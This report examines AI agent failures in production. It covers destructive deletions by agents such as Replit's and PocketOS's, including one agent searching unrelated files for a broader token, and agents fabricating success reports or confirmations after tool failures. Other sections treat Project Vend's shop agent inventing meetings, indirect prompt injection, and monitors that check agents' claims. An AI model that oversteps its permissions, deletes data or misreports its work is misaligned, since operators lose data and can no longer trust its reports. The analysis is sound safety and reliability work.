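Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services let the Kiro agent make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Customers then lost access for 13 hours to a tool for examining their cloud costs. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as small but entirely foreseeable.

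Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role that gave the engineer wider permissions than intended, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The company also disputes the scale of the event, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries and left storage, databases and computing untouched. It says the claim that a second event affected Amazon Web Services is entirely false. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

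Both accounts could be largely true. Kiro could have issued the deletion, and the misconfigured role could have allowed it. The two sides would then mainly disagree about which to call the cause. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro proposed deleting the environment. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation because it sells the product.

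In a separate dispute over outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one incident had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again attributed the damage to its own systems, which had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

### Model error or poor access control

These cases can be read as model errors that a competent engineer would have avoided, or as failures of ordinary access management, where any hurried engineer could have done the same.

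The second reading fits the Supabase and DataTalks.Club cases well. People also paste the wrong address into a settings field, and Prisma's documentation already warned that using the live database as the shadow database might delete all its data. Grigorev says his incident was his own fault, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes it to improper supervision.

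The Replit case is harder to explain this way, because an engineer told to change nothing would be unlikely to delete a database through haste alone. The PocketOS case falls somewhere in between. A tired engineer might delete the wrong volume, but few would search unrelated files for a password to do it. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to carry on. This may often be true, but he works for the company whose system permitted the deletion, and the Supabase agent did stop and reported the damage within minutes.

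Access control is a more dependable way to prevent losses like the PocketOS deletion than improving the model, even where the model clearly erred. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the deletion whatever text the model produced, while a better model would have made the request less likely without ruling it out.

Model errors still matter because agents can send far more commands than people do. Suppose one infrastructure command in 100,000 destroys something by mistake, whether a person or an agent sends it. An engineer who sends 50 a day would make such a mistake about once in 2,000 working days, or eight years, while a group of agents that sends 5,000 a day would make one every 20 days. The real rates are unknown, but a company that gives agents the same permissions as its engineers could face more accidents even if the agents' error rate is no higher.

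### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the safety rules it had violated and said it had guessed. Several headlines called this a confession, but The Verge warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself.

A model answers questions about its own conduct as it answers any others, by generating text that fits the prompt. Here the prompt contained the rules, the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so an apology matching each action to a broken rule was likely, whatever caused the deletion. The model might have written much the same apology if it had confused two volumes, or if the rules had never affected its output. Apart from any reasoning in the trace, it has no log of how it arrived at the earlier tool call, and the harness may have since shortened the history.

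Agents' statements after a failure can also be wrong about plain facts. Vanlightly recounts that the Replit agent told its user a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Supabase agent correctly said that it had destroyed the database, and the developer could confirm this by looking, but nobody can check an agent's stated motive that way.

The trace is better evidence of what happened because it records the order of the tool calls, the file that held the token and the exact request. To find out why it happened, a developer could restore the starting conditions in an isolated copy of the environment and run the task many times, changing one thing at a time. If the deletions stopped when the token was removed but continued when the rules were reworded, the token would be the more important cause. The developer can later use the same setup to test new versions of the agent.

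### Controls that do not depend on the model

According to HotHardware, Crane says that Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules failed at the same time. They were not independent safeguards, because both worked only by influencing the same model's output. The Replit user's instruction to change nothing had the same weakness. Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies about agents that act after being explicitly told to take no action. These reports are second-hand and include no numbers, and written rules probably prevent some bad tool calls. But the harness carries out whatever call the model returns unless other software stops it, which is why *FORTIS* recommends enforcement at the point of the tool call.

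A narrowly scoped token provides that enforcement because the service checks it on every request, whatever the reason. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. A token for PocketOS's staging environment could not have deleted anything in production. But a narrow token offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one, so developers also have to keep other credentials out of its reach. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, where the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share and leaves no token on disk. An agent can still pass a wrong argument to a predefined tool, so he goes too far in claiming that the connection's predefined tools prevent an agent from going rogue.

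Limiting access also works better than listing forbidden commands. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, makes this point, and the Supabase case supports it. A filter that blocked commands containing "drop" or "delete" would have allowed the Prisma command, whose name ends in "diff". Read-only access to the live database would have stopped the reset even if no one had foreseen that command.

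Confirmation works when the service blocks an action until a person approves it through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a message to that person's phone. It adds no protection if the agent can approve the action itself. According to Grigorev's timeline, Terraform ran with automatic approval. The person also needs to see what will change. Grigorev thought the destroy command covered only duplicates, and a list that included the production database would have given him a reason to stop. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and shows them before they take effect. People who approve dozens of harmless steps are likely to approve the next one without reading it, so companies should ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

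A toolmaker can also remove the dangerous command. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database. An agent using it therefore cannot repeat the mistake that emptied the Supabase project.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Within about a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted by software would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already did, and that it had also delayed the deletion of backups. A missing database usually causes visible errors, so staff have a good chance of reversing the deletion before it becomes final. This depends on how quickly monitoring or a customer alerts them, and on whether the agent's token can skip the wait. Recovery also needs testing. In July 2026 a Railway user reported that a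 volume awaiting deletion had attached to a service but remained unreadable (*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*). The refund shop could similarly hold each payment for an hour before sending it.

Separate backups work because no single command can delete both the database and its backups. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could no longer see their backups after an agent deleted the database, and both needed their hosting company to recover the data. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it, so he should find out within a day if a backup is unusable. Even a working backup lacks any data added after it was made. If the last backup was made at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database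 at 11 p.m., about when Grigorev's did, 21 hours of work are lost.

Hostile text in an email or web page, known as indirect prompt injection, can trigger the same destructive calls even when the user's request is harmless and every tool works correctly. Narrow tokens and enforced confirmation still help because the service applies them wherever the instruction came from. But an attacker can keep trying until some wording works, so a low failure rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. Delayed deletion and backups can restore lost data, but they can't retrieve customer records that the agent has sent to an attacker. An agent that reads untrusted text therefore also needs strict limits on which data it can read and where it can send that data.

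## How small errors compound over long tasks and between agents

A single command deleted PocketOS's database, but many other runs fail through mistakes that look harmless at the time, such as a misread date or a total copied wrongly into the next step. Longer runs have more chances for such mistakes, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how quickly the risk grows.

### From steps to runs

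Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting all n steps right is then p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete a 100-step run only 37% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve p^H = s for the number of steps H an agent can complete at a target success rate s, which gives H = ln(s) / ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable run about ten times longer.

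The formula assumes that no errors are corrected. If the agent or its harness catches and undoes 90% of errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, instead of one in 100. The same 100-step run then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999^100), although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

Agents don't always repair that much by themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at 613 pairs of errors, each with an earlier and a later error in the same task. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. They recovered from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, but only 47.5% when the types differed. With a repair rate of 57%, the 100-step run would succeed about 65% of the time. That is only an illustration, because the 56.8% covers errors that followed another error, and an agent may do better or worse on its first. Recovery also takes more work in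 some tasks than in others. An agent can simply retry a failed search, but if it notices a mistaken refund, it still has to get the money back.

Agents correct mistakes best when something outside the model exposes them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning without an outside check do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Querying the refunds table after each payment would therefore help the refund agent more than telling it to double-check its work.

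### Repeated steps and repeated attempts

The formula p^n multiplies probabilities across the steps within one run, while pass^k multiplies them across separate runs of the same task and depends on how failures are spread across tasks.

If an agent that completes 37% of its runs has the same 37% chance on every task, it will succeed on all three attempts at a task (pass^3) only 5% of the time. A shop using it could run failed tasks again. But the agent might instead always complete the same 37 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other 63, which would make its pass^3 37% as well. Retries would then be useless, and the shop would need to find out which kinds of task to keep away from the agent.

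Real results lie between these extremes, though often closer to the second. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and programming tasks, with three runs of each task. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. A tester who read only one run would therefore have seen the same result as in all three for 77.5% of the pairs, but would have been misled about the rest.

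### What task-length measurements show

METR, a research non-profit, has produced the main data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. Neither figure is the time the agent takes.

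Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a half-life could summarise each agent's performance. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is its 50% horizon. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

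Under the proposal, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first analysis, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He also found that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. He thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

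A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original suite, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate would have put its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. The actual 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

Differences in difficulty could explain much of this gap. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent's overall success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 7 minutes, because it is already failing many of the hard tasks, but doesn't fall to 50% until about 44 minutes. The ratio of the first length to the second is 0.16, roughly half of what a constant rate across all tasks predicts. Beyond 44 minutes, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks,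 so the curve flattens. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The probability of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives the constant failure rate Ord had proposed, a lower κ means the rate falls, and a higher κ means it rises. Every model had a κ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, while human professionals had a κ of about 0.37. These results led Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he remained puzzled that the estimated κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other models, since a κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the 80% and 50% time horizons, well above the 0.09 for Opus 4.5. He suspected that there was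 too little data on any one model.

Ord may have given up his hypothesis too readily. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot show that failure rates fall during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, failure rates that stay constant, fall or rise can all produce the same curve if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

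Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. For a task with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of success at length t is e^(−λt), so the chance that two independent runs both succeed (pass^2) is e^(−2λt). That is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The two chances remain equal when averaged over any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. So if failure rates were constant within tasks, pass^2 at one hour would equal the single-run success rate at two hours. A higher pass^2 would suggest that the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

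Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates decline within tasks. When the test compared runs launched at different times, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the original release, and for three of the five leading models that could be compared this way in the updated release. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten leading models in the updated release showed a clear rise. The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as the independence of the runs. Even a real rise could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI tools did much of the mathematics.

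Human time may also be an unreliable measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on METR's updated suite of 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. In that range, a small change in measured success can move a time horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within it, so its ratio of 0.09 is probably less precise than it looks.

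The models' predictions differ most at high reliability, which matters because companies need agents that work more than half the time. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks that take a person about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 15 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A business that needs 99% reliability over an overnight batch therefore has to measure it on batches of that length, since no published horizon can supply the figure.

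### When one mistake makes the next likelier

In the p^n model, a mistake can't affect later steps because it ends the run. Real agents usually continue after a mistake, which stays in the prompt that the model uses to generate its next step.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how earlier errors could make later ones more likely. If q is the chance of failure at a step with no earlier errors, and c measures how much earlier errors add to it, the chance of failure at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). The paper offers this formula only as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Suppose the refund shop runs its overnight batch of 400 returns, with invented values of 0.1% for q and 0.01 for c. The shop should then expect about five mistakes a night, most of them near the end of the batch, compared with 0.4 if earlier errors had no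 effect.

Sinha and colleagues tested for the effect directly by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

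To test whether accuracy fell because of earlier errors or merely because the prompt was getting longer, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way its context makes most likely, so a history full of errors makes another error likely.

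The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer to their previous answers, and the harness had removed the earlier reasoning from the prompt. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

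Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial remedy. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, science and programming, with failed attempts placed in the prompt. The new attempts tended to resemble the failed ones and repeat similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the earlier attempt as incorrect. Frontier models also got worse, though less than small open-weight ones. This is compatible with the finding from the running-total task, where each turn brings a new, simple addition that a model can do without rereading its earlier work. A model revising a failed solution has that solution in its context, as a programming agent usually does when debugging its own code.

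Ordinary test scores may not reveal which agents cope well with earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found little correlation between models' accuracy with a clean prompt and their accuracy after seeing errors. To test how its agent behaves after a mistake, a team should therefore start some test tasks halfway through, with a mistake already in the history.

Long runs make agents less reliable at some abilities than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested three: recognising a record seen earlier, processing the current one, and keeping a count. Over long runs, errors in recognising duplicates rose, while the count stayed correct and processing was stable. But adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. When the rules were repeated before each step, an obvious way to keep an agent on track, duplicate errors appeared in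 every run within 25 steps. The experiments used Qwen3 models of at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may be more reliable. A refund agent that fails to recognise a duplicate could pay the same customer twice.

All these tasks are simpler than office work. Lee analyzed runs from Toolathlon, whose tasks are closer to it and take about 20 turns across applications such as email, calendars and online shops. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After an agent called a tool outside that list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model looked alike for the first half and differed clearly only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift into failure gradually.

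The numbers support that conclusion less firmly than Lee claims. A call to an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent may make several in a row because it has already hit a problem and is looking for a way around it, which would make the calls a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead traces most failures to particular errors of reasoning or planning. If so, planning errors matter far more than their tiny share of GitHub bug reports suggests. They are hard to find even with a full trace, and six recent models acting as judges could not reliably locate them.

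Lee also considers a simple remedy in which a monitor checks each run when it is three-quarters complete and restarts the one-third of runs that have strayed furthest from the usual tools. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs by 8.8 percentage points. A restart resets everything on a benchmark, but in a live shop it would not undo refunds that the first attempt had already issued.

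### Errors that outlast the run

A mistake can persist in an agent's history and in the outside world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning had no outside environment, so they could not separate the two. Its main finding is that removing an error from the history hurts when the error remains in the world. A rollback therefore has to restore both. If a harness deletes the record of a wrong price change but leaves the wrong price in the checkout, the agent loses the information it would need to correct the price.

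Anthropic's Project Vend is an example of this. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, arranged restocking and talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging service. Because the full history would not fit in its prompt, it kept notes and balances in separate files.

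Several of Claudius's mistakes continued to affect the shop after the conversations that produced them. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to get their own prices lowered. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced a plan to end them, but it was offering them again within days. It also stocked up on metal cubes after a customer asked for one as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic reported that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

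Around the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and told customers that it would deliver products in person. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never taken place. According to the notes, the staff had told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. The false note happened to return Claudius to normal, but a later run would have read it as fact.

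In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius better records, including what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the required procedures, but it had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

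Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius from giving money away. This worked less well. Discounts fell sharply, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. A manager that runs on a similar model is likely to be swayed by the same arguments. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters used forged board documents to help persuade the agents to give away stock, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

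Project Vend shows why the p^n model is too simple for an agent with lasting memory. Claudius's mistakes did not end the run, and each new conversation started from the prices, codes and notes that earlier ones had left. But Project Vend is one small shop whose customers enjoyed testing it, so it can't show how often such errors happen or how much one stored error raises the chance of another.

### How errors pass between agents

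Seymour Cash is part of a common design in which several agents share a task. The p^n model also applies to the handoffs this adds. If four agents work in sequence and each passes on correct work 95% of the time, the final result is correct about 81% of the time.

A second agent can also catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose three agents answer the same question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. If they all run on the same model and misread the question in the same way, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the shop pays three times as much without getting more accurate answers.

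*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used classification of failures in these systems. Expert annotators analyzed 150 traces with high agreement (kappa of 0.88), and the researchers then extended the analysis to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They describe 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in how developers specified the system and its roles, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Specification faults were the largest group, at just over 40%. An agent that ignores its assigned role or doesn't know when to stop can fail without any error passing between agents, so many of these failures would call for clearer instructions and stopping rules before more communication.

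In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates in which several agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. The questions covered subjects including medicine, finance, programming and ethics. The group's final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, and the researchers classified the errors in the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. They also had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how each had ended.

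| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreement and decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery and correction | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking with a wrong reading of the question | 8% | 60% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Agents made reasoning errors and misused evidence about as often in successful debates as in failed ones, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues infer that recovery matters more than avoiding the first mistake. This agrees with the repair calculation, but the 94% is less striking than it seems, because a group that made an error and finished with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

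Their figures on majorities don't have this problem. When the majority started with the right answer, the group kept it about 91% of the time. When the majority started with a wrong answer, the group corrected it only about a third of the time. Discussion corrected a wrong answer in 20.7% of all debates and spoiled a right one in 3.6%, but most wrong majorities remained. Agents that started in a correct minority were overruled in 13.5% of debates and prevailed in 5.8%.

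Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority. Giving agents access to documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and debated questions with known answers. Agents that share files, memory and permissions could fail in ways these debates did not test.

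Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents talking to each other as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks with models from three families. By their measure, teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

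These multipliers are more useful for comparing team structures than for predicting how many tasks will fail. They can't be ratios of overall failure rates, because if a single agent failed just 6% of its tasks, 17 times that rate would exceed 100%.

The results for whole tasks depended heavily on the type of work. A coordinated team beat a single agent by 80.9% on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A shop might reasonably use several agents to research suppliers but leave each refund to a single agent.

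A coordinator can stop errors from spreading only if it sees evidence of them. Suppose one agent reports that it has issued a refund, and the coordinator reads the message without checking the payment service. Neither agent would catch the kettle customer's missing $38, or a result that the first agent had invented after a tool error.

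## Failures that the agent does not report

A conventional program that cannot read a database usually stops with an error. An agent often carries on, because a language model produces text whatever its tools return, and an answer based on a failed lookup can look just like one based on a successful lookup. A failure is silent when it raises no alarm because the agent or the system around it reports success or something plausible. The kettle refund failed silently, and the customer's next message could easily lead to another such failure.

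### From a timed-out lookup to a false confirmation

Suppose the customer writes again a week later to ask where the money is. The agent looks up order 4471 and gets the price, $38. It then calls a new tool that checks a refund's status, but the payment service doesn't answer within ten seconds. The shop's developers didn't want a slow service to crash conversations, so their code catches the timeout and returns "status: ok" with an empty result.

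The model's prompt now contains the customer's question, a price and a lookup that apparently succeeded. A reassuring answer is a likely continuation, and the agent writes, "Your refund of $38 has gone through and should reach you within two days." The harness then saves a summary, "refund confirmed", to the customer's record. When the customer complains a third time, a staff member reads the summary and suggests that the customer call the bank.

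The code discarded the timeout error, the model filled the gap with a guess, and the summary presented that guess as a confirmation. Staff and later runs will rely on the confirmation, and nobody can tell from the record that it began as a timeout. Researchers call this kind of unsupported answer a fabrication, a term that doesn't imply the model meant to deceive anyone.

### How often agents claim success they did not achieve

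*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. One agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. In telecom, where the simulated customer could also check whether the service worked, the agent claimed success in only 3% of the failed tasks. That comparison rests on 15 cases in one domain, so something else about the telecom tasks may explain the lower rate.

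Coding agents make similar claims in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that agents gave developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Many of these overstatements accompanied real work. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged report.

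Newer models still claim success after failing, at rates that vary widely with the task and harness. On the robot tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), Astra falsely claimed success after 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two set-ups of Claude Opus did so after 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs. On another set of robot tasks, *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so at the end of 70.9%. Most of these false claims could be detected from images the agent already had. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

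### What agents do when a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a testbed that makes tools fail on purpose to find out what triggers fabrication. The agent gets eight tools that work on real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and needs two to seven tool calls. When the agent makes a preselected call, the testbed triggers one of nine faults. Some faults, such as timeouts, clear on half of all retries. Others never clear, so the agent must find another route or admit that it can't finish.

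Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults. They graded each final answer as correct, as fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or as an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result).

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
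| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, an old, small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, at 19.0%. An agent that usually recovers from faults may therefore still be unreliable when it fails to recover.

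Incomplete data caused the most trouble because it looked valid. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. When a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. In a further experiment that changed only what the failed call returned, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal.

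This is good evidence that the content of a failed result matters. The broader claim that the type of fault matters more than the model also holds in these runs, but the difference is small. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. Most of the variance came from other sources, such as differences between tasks.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single value that only one tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never supplied it. Under a prompt typical of deployed agents, the model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool returned "status: error". When the tool returned "status: ok" with the value blacked out, the model invented one or the other 45.3% of the time.

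The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, by contrast, fabricated after 14.7% of timeouts, although a timeout is an explicit error. This may be because longer tasks give a model more material for building a plausible answer. The two studies also count fabrication differently, since Kaynar and colleagues include any wrong value, even an arithmetic mistake after a successful retry. An explicit error therefore makes fabrication less likely, but probably doesn't eliminate it in multi-step work.

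### A second model that checks claims against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor built around a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. An early version prompted the model to judge whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones, because the model had no way to verify the answers.

In the later version, ordinary code does most of the checking. It extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. After a veto, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. Once an error has appeared, the model also monitors the run and can add instructions, such as telling the agent to stop retrying.

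With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives only half the rows, its total still matches those rows. With no visible error, the monitor often did not start. Instructing the agent to report missing data and never invent values cut fabrications to 13.7% overall but did not help with incomplete data.

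The code would also miss the shop's false confirmation. The message would pass because the $38 figure appears in the order lookup, even though no tool output supports the claim that the refund went through. To catch the error, the shop has to check whether the refund was actually issued.

### Why the two judges disagreed

Researchers often use a model to label what an agent did wrong. To test this, Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the same 216 runs into categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. The two models chose the same category 67% of the time.

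Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. The judges agreed on 67% of the behaviour labels, with a kappa of 0.58, which implies chance agreement of about 21%: (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58.

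The same judges agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.91) when they compared final answers with the known correct ones and chose among the three outcomes. This kind of comparison, which outcome graders rely on, is much more consistent than labelling behaviour. A team that tracks behaviour labels from one version of its agent to the next could therefore mistake a judge's inconsistency for a change in the agent.

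In the experiment, the judges had both a correct answer to refer to and fewer categories to confuse, so the results can't show how much each change helped. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because both judges are Claude models and could make the same mistake.

### Silent failures in one running system

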